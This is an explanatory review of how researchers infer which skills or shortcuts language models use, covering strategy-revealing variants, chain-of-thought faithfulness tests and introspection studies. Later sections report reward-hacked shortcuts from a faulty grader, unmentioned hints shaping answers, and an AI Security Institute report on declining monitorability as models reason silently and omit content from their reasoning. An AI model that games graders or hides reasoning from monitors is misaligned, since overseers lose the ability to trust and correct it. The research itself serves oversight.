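Shuffling the labels is a stricter test. Arda and colleagues measured how well a model's estimated mastery of a skill matched its accuracy on new questions labelled with that skill, after removing the part that the model's general strength could explain. They then shuffled the new questions' labels within each benchmark and left the mastery estimates unchanged.

| What the comparison holds constant | Correlation with real labels | Correlation with shuffled labels |
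|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of the 5 benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | – |

Well over half of the first correlation remains when the labels are shuffled, so much of it reflects which benchmark a question comes from. The second row is better evidence for the labels, because its correlation disappears when the labels are wrong. But almost none of that correlation remains once the comparison also accounts for a model's accuracy on each subtask. GPT-4o-mini saw the subtask's name when it wrote the labels, so many of them may work largely as finer names for the subtasks. Arda and colleagues did not retrain the whole system on shuffled labels, which would show how much of the 0.989 depends on correct labels. The number of skills makes little difference to prediction, since the AUC stayed between 0.716 and 0.721 whether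 they used 50 clusters or 500.

Educational testing has the same limit. In *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use a similar neural model to compare Q-matrices for a physics test, but they do not treat better fit as "definitive evidence of cognitive validity".

Cui and colleagues found that models often answer a question correctly while failing others that cover its prerequisites, and they suspect that these correct answers come from surface patterns. They may be right, but human learners met the prerequisites for only 72.7% of their correct answers. A fifth of the labels are also wrong, so some mismatches between answers and labels would appear even if the models worked as the curriculum assumes.

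People who only want to pick a good model for a question can often ignore how the model gets its answers. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates how much of each general ability a question demands. These ratings predicted success on new tasks and benchmarks better than methods based on embeddings or fine-tuning did.

SkillEval's labels carried over less well to new benchmarks. Arda and colleagues left two benchmarks out of the training. On one, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, routing did about as well as always using the strongest model. On the other, which tests instruction-following, the chosen models answered correctly only 41.0% of the time, less than the 43.7% expected from picking models at random. Some of the skills in that benchmark had no training questions, but most of its questions involved only skills that did.

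## Why does a correct answer not show which skill produced it?

Different strategies often lead to the same answer. A longer test doesn't help if the strategies give the same answer to every question. Averaging the results can also mislead, because the average may look as if everyone used one strategy when most people used others. Psychologists learned this by studying children doing sums. To tell strategies apart, researchers who study language models now look for questions on which the strategies give different answers.

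### How averages hid the way children add

This warning goes back to *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (Newell, 1972), in which Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, told experimental psychologists to know the method a subject uses for a task and never to average over methods. He reasoned that people can choose how to do a task. A psychologist who knows a person's goals, the task and the fixed limits of human thinking can work out which methods the person could use, but can't predict what the person will do without knowing which method they chose.

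Newell wrote that averaging over methods yields "garbage or, even worse, spurious regularity". In his classic example, each person learns something all at once, but some do so on the second try and others on the fifth, so the average score rises smoothly, as if people learned gradually. He also pointed to David Klahr's measurements of how quickly people can say how many dots they see. Each extra dot seemed to add 66 milliseconds, but the figure fell to 25 when Klahr looked only at trials in which one person didn't move their eyes.

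*Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988) describes a case in which an average misled researchers for about 15 years. Psychologists believed that first and second graders add small numbers by counting up from the larger one. On 3 + 6, a child would think "6, 7, 8, 9". If all children do this, the time they take should rise in a straight line with the smaller number, and studies in Europe and North America found that it did.

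In 1987 Siegler repeated the measurement and got the same result, but he also asked the children how they had solved each problem. They described five strategies, and most children reported using at least three. They reported counting up from the larger number on only 36% of trials. On those trials, the size of the smaller number explained 86% of the variance in solution times. For each of the other strategies, it explained less than 40%. Young children could hardly have matched their times to their reports on purpose, so the timing is good evidence that the reports were mostly right.

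A made-up example shows how the average can hide the mixture. Suppose that children are adding 6 and a smaller number m. A third of the time they count up from 6, a third of the time they count from one, and otherwise they remember the answer. If each count takes one second, and remembering takes one second in all, the three strategies take m, 6 + m and 1 seconds. The average time is

(m + (6 + m) + 1) / 3 = (2m + 7) / 3

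This is a straight line in m, even though two thirds of the answers came from other strategies. A researcher who assumed that all the children counted up from 6 would just conclude that each count takes two thirds of a second.

Children's reports are not always right, either. In a later study, Siegler and Eric Jenkins found that some children said they had counted from one when they had audibly started at the larger number.

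### Right for the wrong reasons

*Right for the Wrong Reasons*, a 2019 paper by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, raised the same problem for language models. Models then were much smaller than today's and were usually trained for one task, in this case deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first. For instance, if the first is "The actor paid the doctor on Friday", then "The actor paid the doctor" follows. Models scored well on the standard test, but McCoy and colleagues suspected that a model could do so just by checking whether the first sentence contained all the words of the second.

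They therefore wrote pairs of sentences on which this check gives the wrong answer. "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor", but the second sentence doesn't follow. The models, including BERT, one of the best at the time, mostly answered that it did. The standard test had too few such pairs to reveal the shortcut. The models did much better after training on additional pairs of this kind. Their earlier failure therefore seems to have come from what their training rewarded, since the networks were able to learn a better strategy.

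### Choosing questions on which strategies disagree

McCoy and colleagues' approach works for many other skills. A tester lists the strategies a solver might be using, works out the answer each strategy would give on different versions of a problem, and gives the solver the versions where those answers differ.

In the problem about Mia, who buys 3 boxes of 24 pencils and gives away 17, a solver can read the story and do what it describes, or just multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third.

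| Version of the story | Reading the story | Multiplying, then subtracting |
|---|---|---|
| Mia gives away 17 pencils | 55 | 55 |
| Mia finds 17 more pencils | 89 | 55 |
| Boxes of 24 cost 5 dollars each; Mia buys 3 and gives away 17 pencils | 55 | 117 |

Suppose a solver is equally likely to use either strategy and carries it out correctly 90% of the time. A correct answer to the first version doesn't change the probability of either strategy, because both produce it equally often. On the second version, someone who multiplies and subtracts would get 89 only through a lucky slip, say 1% of the time. After a correct answer there, the probability that the solver read the story rises from 50% to 90/91, or about 99%.

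Wrong answers can be just as informative. On the second version, 55 suggests the shortcut, while 79 suggests that the solver read the story but miscalculated 3 × 24 as 62. A test that only counts errors would score both answers the same.

The 99% holds only if the list of strategies is complete. A solver could also get the first two versions right by using words such as "gives away" and "finds" to decide whether to subtract or add. To rule this out, the tester needs a story in which Mia finds that 17 of her pencils are broken and throws them out. A correct answer rules out only strategies that would have failed on that question, and the tester has to think of those strategies first.

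A tester can sometimes find suitable questions without writing new versions. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked models to compare things by size, as in "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" They also asked the models for the numbers, such as each river's length. A model that uses its knowledge should choose the river it said was longer, but a model that relies on surface cues, such as how well known each river is, will sometimes choose the other.

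A simple statistical model that used only the surface cues predicted the choices of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters better than those models' own numbers did. These models often had the relevant knowledge but seem not to have used it. Models with 32 billion parameters relied more on their numbers when those numbers were more reliable. When Lehmann and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning first, models of every size relied more on the numbers.

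### Two-step questions without a direct association

Suppose a model has to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It could recall that Johansson was born in 1984 and that Los Angeles hosted the 1984 Games. But it could also answer "United States" without using the year, because many texts mention Johansson and the United States together.

In 2024, Yang and colleagues built a test and tried to keep such questions out of it. They excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the models' training text, and questions whose answer a model could guess from part of the wording. The models had to answer without writing down any steps. The researchers then measured how often a model that knew both facts separately could combine them.

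The best models combined the facts about 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year. Someone labelling these questions would probably give them all the same label, such as "two-step factual reasoning", and their average score would hide the difference.

*Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), reports that removing the shortcuts cut performance to nearly a third, and concludes that much of the apparent reasoning ability is illusory. That seems fair for unfiltered tests, but a model that gets 80% on the filtered country questions can clearly combine some facts. Internal evidence, such as traces of the intermediate answer in the network, also suggests that models sometimes take both steps.

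A filter of this kind can miss things, because nobody can check all the text a large model has seen. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by inventing facts. They trained four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", always putting the two facts in separate documents. For 450 pairs, the training also included the combined question and its answer, to teach the models the task. They then tested whether the models could combine the facts in another 243 pairs, for which the training had included only the separate facts.

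The models could recall the separate facts and usually combined them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. They did better when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. Success with shared documents may not mean that the model combined the two facts, though, because a model that has seen Russ and Showing together can link them directly.

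Balesni and colleagues then paired an invented fact with a real one. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala and asked who created that person's favourite language. The model knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would be expected to answer around 64% of the two-step questions correctly if it combined the facts whenever it knew both. It answered about 20% correctly without writing any steps. This is still well above chance, and Balesni and colleagues consider it definitive evidence that the model can reason in two steps internally.

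The invented facts rule out a remembered link between the person and the final answer, but they may not show that the model first finds the intermediate answer and then uses it to look up the next fact. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) examined two-step questions in a simplified network and in GPT-2. With a small addition to the training data, the networks could answer new combinations, but they still tended to use a shortcut instead of going step by step. Those networks are far smaller than Llama 3 8B, so the finding may not hold for it. Still, a question that can't be answered by remembered association may allow more than one internal method.

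### Riddles with the trick removed

A riddle asks how a cowboy could ride into town on Sunday, stay one night and ride out on Sunday. The usual answer is that his horse is called Sunday. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changed the second Sunday to Monday. The question still looks like a riddle, but answering it only requires knowing that Monday comes after Sunday.

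They made 30 such pairs and asked each of nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, every question ten times. The models had to give one answer and explain it in a sentence, with extended thinking switched off. On average, the models got 84.9% of the original riddles right, but only 50.7% of the altered ones.

The errors also fit the idea that the models were responding to the form of a riddle. In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models looked for a trick or an unusual meaning. If the altered questions had simply been harder, the mistakes would probably have been more varied.

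Fascendini and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorised the riddles. They gave each model the first 40% of the words of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the rest almost exactly for 43% of the riddles. In general, the more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

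But the two models that remembered the riddles best performed very differently on the altered ones. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 97.7% to 34.6%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 96.0% to 86.0%. So a model can remember a riddle without giving the remembered answer when the question changes. The nine-model average of 50.7% describes neither model well, and Newell warned against this sort of average.

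The 100 people recruited through Princeton University showed the opposite pattern, getting 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered riddles right. Their success on the altered riddles shows that most of these questions made sense. Comparing people with models on the originals is less useful, because Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, while the models had probably met many of the riddles in training.

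The pairs do not always separate the two strategies. The answer key classes the intended answers to five of the 30 original riddles as literal, including a sponge for "What is full of holes and can still hold water?" Some altered riddles also have a valid trick answer. The horse could still be called Sunday if the cowboy rode it out on a Monday. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to score only against the intended answer, but after seeing the responses they decided to accept valid trick answers in their main results. Models did worse on altered riddles under either scoring rule.

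It is unclear how much extended thinking would have helped, and evidence from another kind of altered question gives some reason for doubt. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models economics problems with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage reduced accuracy as much in models that reason by default as in models without a reasoning mode. However, this result compares different models, while a study of nested sentences tested the same models with thinking on and off.

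### Nested sentences about unlikely events

In "The cat that the dog chased meowed", a reader can work out from the grammar that the dog did the chasing. A reader who ignores the grammar could guess the same thing, since dogs often chase cats. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) compares sentences like this with others such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail", where a guess based on knowledge of the world would be wrong.

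They wrote 360 sentences, half plausible and half implausible, with between one and six nested clauses. For example, "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over" has two. Their 9,720 questions ranged from what each person or thing did to what chain of events led to an action. They first tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 without thinking. They then tested Claude and Gemini with thinking on, along with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same family as DeepSeek-V3.

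When the models answered without thinking first, they did about equally well on plausible and implausible sentences with one or two nested clauses. With three or more, they did better on the plausible sentences, and the gap grew to more than nine percentage points at six clauses. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that models turn to associations between words as the grammar gets harder.

The effect varied with the question. When asked what someone or something did, the models were right 78.8% of the time on plausible sentences and 51.2% on implausible ones. When a question described something only by what had happened to it, as in "What did the entity that was chased do?", the gap was 1.8 points. On questions about the consequences of an action, the models did slightly better on implausible sentences, but they got most of these questions wrong in both cases. The models probably handled different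 questions in different ways, since a single switch from grammar to guessing wouldn't produce this pattern.

Thinking mode made a large difference, which also depended on the question. For Claude, the percentages correct on sentences with six nested clauses were:

| Questions | Plausible, no thinking | Implausible, no thinking | Plausible, thinking | Implausible, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80.9 | 43.0 | 94.6 | 91.9 |
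| Medium | 55.7 | 57.4 | 84.1 | 71.0 |
| Hard | 18.0 | 15.6 | 58.8 | 60.8 |

On the easy questions, thinking almost closed a 38-point gap. On the medium questions, it opened a 13-point gap where there had been almost none, because accuracy rose more on the plausible sentences. Thinking also raised Gemini's and DeepSeek's accuracy more on plausible sentences. Thinking made the models more accurate overall, but it didn't reliably make them less sensitive to plausibility.

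The biggest weakness of this study is that the plausible and implausible sentences contain different nouns and verbs. One implausible sentence, about a skunk, a lion, a bat and an elephant, ends with "sprayed at trumpeted at echolocated roared". Besides describing unlikely events, it uses rare verbs, and it is hard to see where one verb ends and the next begins. Single unusual verbs don't seem to be the main problem, since Claude got 95.4% of the easy questions right on implausible sentences with one nested clause. But a string of four such verbs could cause errors even in a model that relies entirely on grammar.

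Swapping the animals in the first example would avoid this. "The dog that the cat chased meowed" has the same words and grammar, and only the events are odd. Madhusudan and colleagues considered giving the same animals and people implausible actions but found it impractical for long sentences. They also argue that familiar word combinations are part of what makes a sentence plausible. That argument is reasonable if the aim is to show that familiar wording helps models, but it is a weaker defence of the claim that models stopped analysing the grammar.

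The human comparison is too small to settle the matter. It had 24 volunteers and only one sentence of each type at each of the first four levels, and three people answered six questions on each sentence. On plausible sentences, people's accuracy was 83% at one level of nesting, 39% at three and 72% at four. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that people may switch strategies, but the only plausible sentence at level three may just have been unusually confusing.

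### What a changed question leaves open

Changed questions show how a model behaves across a family of similar problems, but not what it did on the original. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the altered riddles, so it must have been able to take a question literally when there was no trick. It could still have recalled the answer to every original riddle it knew. Similarly, a pupil who works out 47 × 36 on paper may remember that 25 × 16 is 400.

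This matters less if the original question is nothing special. Suppose a tester writes 100 new problems, picks one as the original and uses the rest as variants. Nothing distinguishes the original from the variants, so if a model uses a strategy on 90% of the set, there is a 90% chance that it used it on the original. That is still only a probability, and it doesn't apply to a famous riddle or a benchmark question that has been online for years.

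Changing a question may also change the solver's strategy. Siegler and Jenkins gave 4- and 5-year-olds problems such as 24 + 3 and 2 + 23, which are tedious to solve by counting from one but easy by counting up from the larger number. Within two sessions, the children's use of the easier strategy rose from 15% to 65% of the trials on which they counted. A psychologist who had tested only these problems would have greatly overestimated how often the children had been using that strategy on ordinary sums. The children kept using it when they went back to ordinary problems. A language model whose weights stay fixed won't carry a new habit between separate prompts, but it may still treat an unusual question differently from a familiar one.

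Failure on a variant also doesn't prove that the model lacked the skill or the knowledge. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small network from scratch on invented facts. Some facts appeared in training both on their own and as parts of two-step questions, while others appeared only on their own. The network learned to answer new two-step questions when the second fact had already appeared in a two-step question. When the second fact had appeared only on its own, the network almost always failed, even though it could state that fact perfectly when asked directly.

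Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to the upper layers, which had learned to output these facts but not to use them in a second step. They trained those layers further on the same single facts, in the form the facts take midway through the network's computation. Performance on the failed questions improved substantially, although the extra training included no two-step questions. A tester who saw only the original failures might have wrongly concluded that the network didn't know the facts, or that it couldn't combine facts at all.

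A tester can distinguish a missing skill from a harder question by adding a control version that is harder in the same way but for which all the listed strategies still give the same answer. In Mia's problem, the tester could replace "pencils" with a rare word and keep the operations the same. If accuracy drops as much as it does when Mia finds pencils instead of giving them away, the unfamiliar wording could explain both drops. If accuracy drops only when the required operation changes, the shortcut is the better explanation.

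In a common check on multiple-choice tests, researchers show a model only the answer options, without the question. If the model still chooses correctly more often than chance, they may suspect that it relies on superficial cues. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined what reasoning models wrote during this check and found five strategies. One used shallow cues, but in others the models recalled relevant facts, noticed that an option was false, or guessed the missing question and then answered it. The full test might well be meant to measure those skills. This finding relies on the models' written reasoning, so it holds only to the extent that the reasoning reflects how they reached their answers.

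## Does a model's written reasoning show which skills it used?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is the easiest way to look for the skills they used. The text can be good evidence on hard problems, because the model may need it to reach the answer. But a model can also write plausible steps for an answer it reached in another way. Researchers therefore test whether the answer depends on the text, either by altering the text or by stopping the model partway through writing it and asking for its answer.

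### Text as working memory

A language model has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. If a calculation needs more steps in a row than the layers can carry out, the model can't finish it before producing the next token. But it can write down an intermediate result, which becomes part of the input, and then use all its layers again for the next step. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argues that hard tasks therefore force a model to use its written reasoning as working memory.

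Suppose a model multiplies 4,127 by 3,986 and writes "4,127 × 6 = 24,762" in its reasoning. If it later reads this number back and adds it to a total, then multiplying by a single digit was a visible step in the computation.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested whether small models need their written steps to reach the answer. Qwen 2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, wrote solutions to 200 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. Garcia cut the text off after each step and had the model answer immediately. It got 1.5% right with no steps, 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% when it finished the solution. Of the problems it eventually solved, it could answer only 3.5% after the first step. A model with 7 billion parameters gave similar results. Neither model can have started with the answer and written steps to fit it, except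 perhaps on a few problems.

Extra text might help a model even if the content doesn't matter, because each additional token gives the model more computation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models solved more problems after writing or reading meaningless filler, such as rows of dots. Those gains came mostly from models specially trained to use filler, so this effect is probably not the main explanation for Garcia's result. But a rise in accuracy alone doesn't show that the model carried out the steps it wrote.

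### Labelling the strategy in a text

If a model's written reasoning is a fair record, a reader can label the strategy in it. TruthQuest is a set of 2,400 puzzles about people who always tell the truth or always lie. In one, A says that if C is a truth-teller, then B is a liar. B says that A is a truth-teller if and only if C is a liar. C says that A is a truth-teller.

One way to solve it is to suppose that A is a liar. C's statement is then false, so C is a liar too. But A's statement is about what follows if C is a truth-teller, and logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. A liar can't make a true statement, so A is a truth-teller. That makes C a truth-teller and B a liar.

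Another solver can reach the answer without supposing anything. C's statement means that A and C are the same kind. B says they are different, so B is a liar. This makes A's statement true, so A and C are truth-tellers.

Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, call these strategies "supposition following" and "chain construction". They took both labels from earlier work by Mondorf and Plank, along with two others. In the "compound" strategy, the solver keeps combining relationships into intermediate conclusions, and in "concatenation" the solver merges several statements into one. They wrote a prompt for each strategy and compared the responses with those to a prompt that named no strategy. For each prompt, they labelled 100 responses by hand from each of two models, Phi-4 and R1-Distill, a small model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1.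 The percentages that followed each strategy were:

| Strategy | Phi-4, no strategy named | Phi-4, strategy named | R1-Distill, no strategy named | R1-Distill, strategy named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposition following | 88 | 99 | 64 | 81 |
| Chain construction | 12 | 61 | 11 | 53 |
| Compound | 12 | 81 | 34 | 78 |
| Concatenation | 17 | 55 | 2 | 32 |

Some responses used more than one strategy, so the columns for the neutral prompt add up to more than 100. Under that prompt, both models clearly used supposition following more than any other strategy. The other prompts changed what they wrote.

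The prompts hardly changed how often the models were right. Phi-4 solved between 45.1% and 49.0% of the puzzles with each of the five prompts, and R1-Distill between 61.4% and 63.4%. Perhaps the strategies work about equally well on these puzzles, or the prompts may have changed the wording much more than the computation. We can't tell which from the labels, because the annotators saw only the text.

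Phi-4 solved 82.9% of the puzzles with at least one of the four strategy prompts. Zhang and colleagues infer that the model would do much better if it could choose the best strategy for each puzzle. But Phi-4's answers were randomly sampled, and four independent tries, each with about a 47% chance of success, would include at least one right answer 92% of the time. The 82.9% is therefore weak evidence that different strategies suit different puzzles.

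### Four criteria for a faithful text

Barez and colleagues set out four criteria that a text must meet to be a faithful explanation of an answer. One of their examples is a right triangle with two shorter sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a model writes that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm and that 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm. A reader would probably label this solution "Pythagorean theorem, addition". It could fail each criterion as follows:

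| Criterion | What it requires | How the solution could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Changing a step would change the conclusion | The model remembers this triangle and answers 30 even if someone changes the 13 to 14 |
| Causal dependence | The conclusion comes from the written reasoning | The prompt contains the false sum 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, and the model answers 32 because of it |
| Completeness | The text includes everything important that led to the conclusion | The model copies the 32 without mentioning that it was in the prompt |
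| Soundness | The steps follow the rules of correct reasoning | The model writes that the third side is 16, then adds 13 without comment |

Relevance and dependence correspond to the condition that a skill counts as used only if the output depends on it. Completeness matters because incomplete written reasoning may leave out a skill or shortcut that the model used.

Soundness is less important for this purpose. A pupil who applies the Pythagorean theorem and gets the square root wrong has still used the theorem. Barez and colleagues say that soundness is not a strict requirement, since a model can reason badly, although they also describe the four criteria as jointly necessary. An unsound text can still be a useful clue. If a model writes 16 but then adds 13, it must have got the 13 in some way that it didn't write down.

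Models' written reasoning often fails the completeness criterion. In a 2025 experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, researchers added hints to the prompt and looked at the answers that changed because of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in about 39%.

However, written steps that don't mention a hint may still have contributed to the answer. The Brazilian magazine article *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (Exame, 2026) reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that a hint can influence the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that didn't mention the hint passed other tests of faithfulness. A model given "30" in the prompt might apply the Pythagorean theorem, get 31, and check its work because of the hint. Both the hint and the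 theorem would then have contributed to the answer, and a reader who labelled the text "Pythagorean theorem" would have correctly identified a skill the model used.

### What happens when someone changes the steps

Researchers commonly test a step's relevance by putting an error into it, having the model read the altered solution, and seeing whether its answer changes. If accuracy falls, they conclude that the step was important. Lanham and colleagues popularised such tests in 2023. In one example, a model still answered that √144 is 12 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12". The model may not have needed the step, or it may have found the answer another way once the step was gone.

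Garcia found a further problem with these tests. Solutions in GSM8K end with a line such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia corrupted the last third of each solution, including this line, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the first or middle third made no real difference. This result doesn't establish that the important calculations come at the end, because the last third also contains the stated answer.

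Garcia then removed the answer line and left the rest of the reasoning in place. Corrupting the last third then lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%. Most of the earlier drop came from the answer line, which the model seems to have copied.

To compare the effects of the steps and the answer line, Garcia varied them separately on 300 problems. Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy, in percent, was:

| | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
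|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100 | 40 |
| Corrupted steps | 95 | 2 |

When the answer line was right, the model hardly needed correct steps. In a larger test with correct steps and a wrong answer line, it gave the wrong answer on 63% of 500 trials and the right one on 28%. An inability to follow the steps doesn't fully explain this, because in a related test with the steps but no answer line, the model got 58% of the problems right, compared with 6% when it saw only the question.

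The answer line can therefore make useful steps look useless. If a researcher corrupts an early step and the answer stays the same, the model may have copied the correct answer from the end. Garcia ran a test modelled on Lanham and colleagues' with and without the answer line, using GSM8K problems. The last third of the solution looked by far the most important when the answer line was present, but the middle third mattered most when it was removed. Even then, corrupting the middle third lowered accuracy by only about six points.

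These tests also measure how a model reads a finished solution, which may differ from how it writes one. When Qwen 2.5-3B read solutions it had written itself, it followed a wrong final line 69% of the time. But when Garcia stopped it while it was writing, it usually didn't have the answer until it had worked through several steps.

The results cover open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. The larger models followed the wrong answer line less often. Three models with about 7 billion parameters followed it at least 98% of the time, compared with 30% for Phi-4, which has 14 billion, and 1% for Qwen 2.5-32B. Garcia gave some of the smaller models a more forceful wrong ending, which exaggerates the trend, but the trend also appears among Qwen 2.5 models tested on the original format. Their rate fell from 59% at 7 billion parameters to 6% at 14 billion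 and 1% at 32 billion.

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) likewise reports that larger models follow their written steps more. But Barez and colleagues cite Lanham and colleagues' evidence that explanations become less faithful as models grow. Both findings could be right, since a larger model may follow its steps more closely when it uses them but also solve more problems without them.

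### Confidence that comes too early

Garcia's method of stopping a model partway can also reveal when a model has settled on an answer before doing the work. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, developed a test for this that doesn't require knowing the right answer. After each written step, they add markers that end the reasoning and open the answer, then record the probabilities the model gives to the next token. Their measure of confidence is

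C = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, and the sum covers every token in the model's vocabulary. C is 0 if the model is certain of one token, −0.69 if it is evenly split between two, and −1.39 if it is evenly split among four. Zhang and colleagues plot C over the course of the solution and measure the area under the curve. A model that is certain after the second of ten steps gets a higher score than one that stays split between several answers until the end.

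They tested the method on solutions they knew to be shortcuts, which they produced in three ways. In some prompts, they wrote that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a particular value. They also trained models on questions with the answer hidden in the prompt, for example as the question's number, and trained others with a faulty grader that accepted any mathematics answer divisible by 5. They counted a solution as a shortcut if the answer was right with the hint but wrong without it, or if only the faulty grader accepted it.

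They tested three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters on mathematics and code questions. On the AUC scale, where guessing gives 0.5, the method separated shortcuts from other solutions as follows:

| Source of the shortcut | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion in the prompt | 0.78–0.83 | 0.64–0.71 |
| Answer hidden in the prompt | 0.86–0.94 | 0.69–0.77 |
| Faulty grader | 0.90–0.95 | 0.70–0.77 |

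Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o read the solutions and look for signs of a shortcut. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed shortcuts and false alarms, GPT-4o reached 0.59 to 0.66 on the mathematics questions, and the confidence method reached 0.73 to 0.95. Part of this advantage may come from tuning, because they chose the method's cut-off to maximise F1 on a separate set of examples. Still, the shortcuts were evidently hard to spot from the text alone.

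High confidence at the start doesn't show which shortcut a model took, or even that it took one. A model that has memorized 25 × 16 will have high confidence in 400 before it writes anything. If it then writes out long multiplication, the method would correctly suggest that the answer didn't need those steps, but recall is a normal way to solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues used hard mathematics questions, whose answers a model is less likely to have memorized.

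The formula also doesn't account for which answer the model is confident in, so a model that is sure of 55 at first and later sure of 89 gets the same score as one that is sure of 89 throughout. And it uses only the first token of the answer, which reveals little about a long one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the results on code are weaker because the answers are long.

### Hard problems without written steps

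The argument from working memory is strongest for problems that a model can't solve without writing, and there are fewer of those than there used to be. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening, including models' need to write out their reasoning. According to AISI figures in the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any steps that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. The model answers much faster than the student would.

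The ability to reason without writing may come largely from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. If so, the ability is likely to keep growing as pretraining improves, even if developers don't train models to write less.

A few years ago, a correct solution to a ten-minute competition problem was good evidence that the model had needed some of its written steps. For a model like GPT-6 Astra, it no longer is. But a model that can solve a problem without writing may still use the steps when it does write them. Similarly, a person who can work out 25 × 16 mentally may still use paper, and then the written work is their method. To find out whether the model used its written steps on a given problem, researchers have to test that solution, for example by asking for the answer before the model has finished writing them.

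Even on problems that require writing, the text may become less detailed. A model that can carry out ten minutes' worth of human reasoning internally needs to write only the main results of a two-hour problem, and a reader would have to guess which skills produced each one. AISI also instructed models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models managed this better than earlier ones but had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. A step's absence from the text is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't take it, especially in a short solution.

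### Could a model report its own skills?

Instead of reading a solution, one could ask the model which skills it used. Such a report is useful only if the model has some access to its own computation. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, judge reports about internal states by four criteria, which they take from work by Jack Lindsey:

- **Accuracy:** the report correctly describes the internal state.
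- **Grounding:** the report depends on that state, so a different state would have led to a different report.
- **Internality:** the model doesn't infer the state from text it has already produced.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the report comes from a representation of the state itself, and is not a direct translation of the state into words.

Their experiment tested a much simpler kind of report than one about skills. They showed a model ten labelled words and, in some trials, added a pattern associated with some concept to its activations at one of the words, without changing the text. The model had to name the altered position or answer "none".

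The three models identified the correct position in 44% to 66% of the altered trials, averaged over six ways of labelling the positions. Guessing among the ten positions would give 10%. When nothing had changed, the models correctly answered "none" 63% to 89% of the time. The 44% to 66% is partly due to selection, because Zou and colleagues had kept the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials.

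The design meets the first three criteria fairly well. Zou and colleagues chose the altered position, so they could check each answer. They could also move the alteration and see whether the report changed to match. They scored only the first token, before the model had produced any text to draw on.

The evidence for the fourth criterion is indirect. Zou and colleagues found one group of attention heads that influenced whether the model reported a change and another that influenced which position it named. When they reset the first group to its normal state, the model answered "none" much more often, even when the second group still carried the location. They argue that this wouldn't happen if the model translated the alteration directly into a position label.

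Critics of such experiments have suggested that models may detect only that something is unusual. Zou and colleagues don't see this as a rival explanation, because detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection. They also found that random patterns of the same strength produced hardly any correct reports, so the models weren't responding to just any disturbance.

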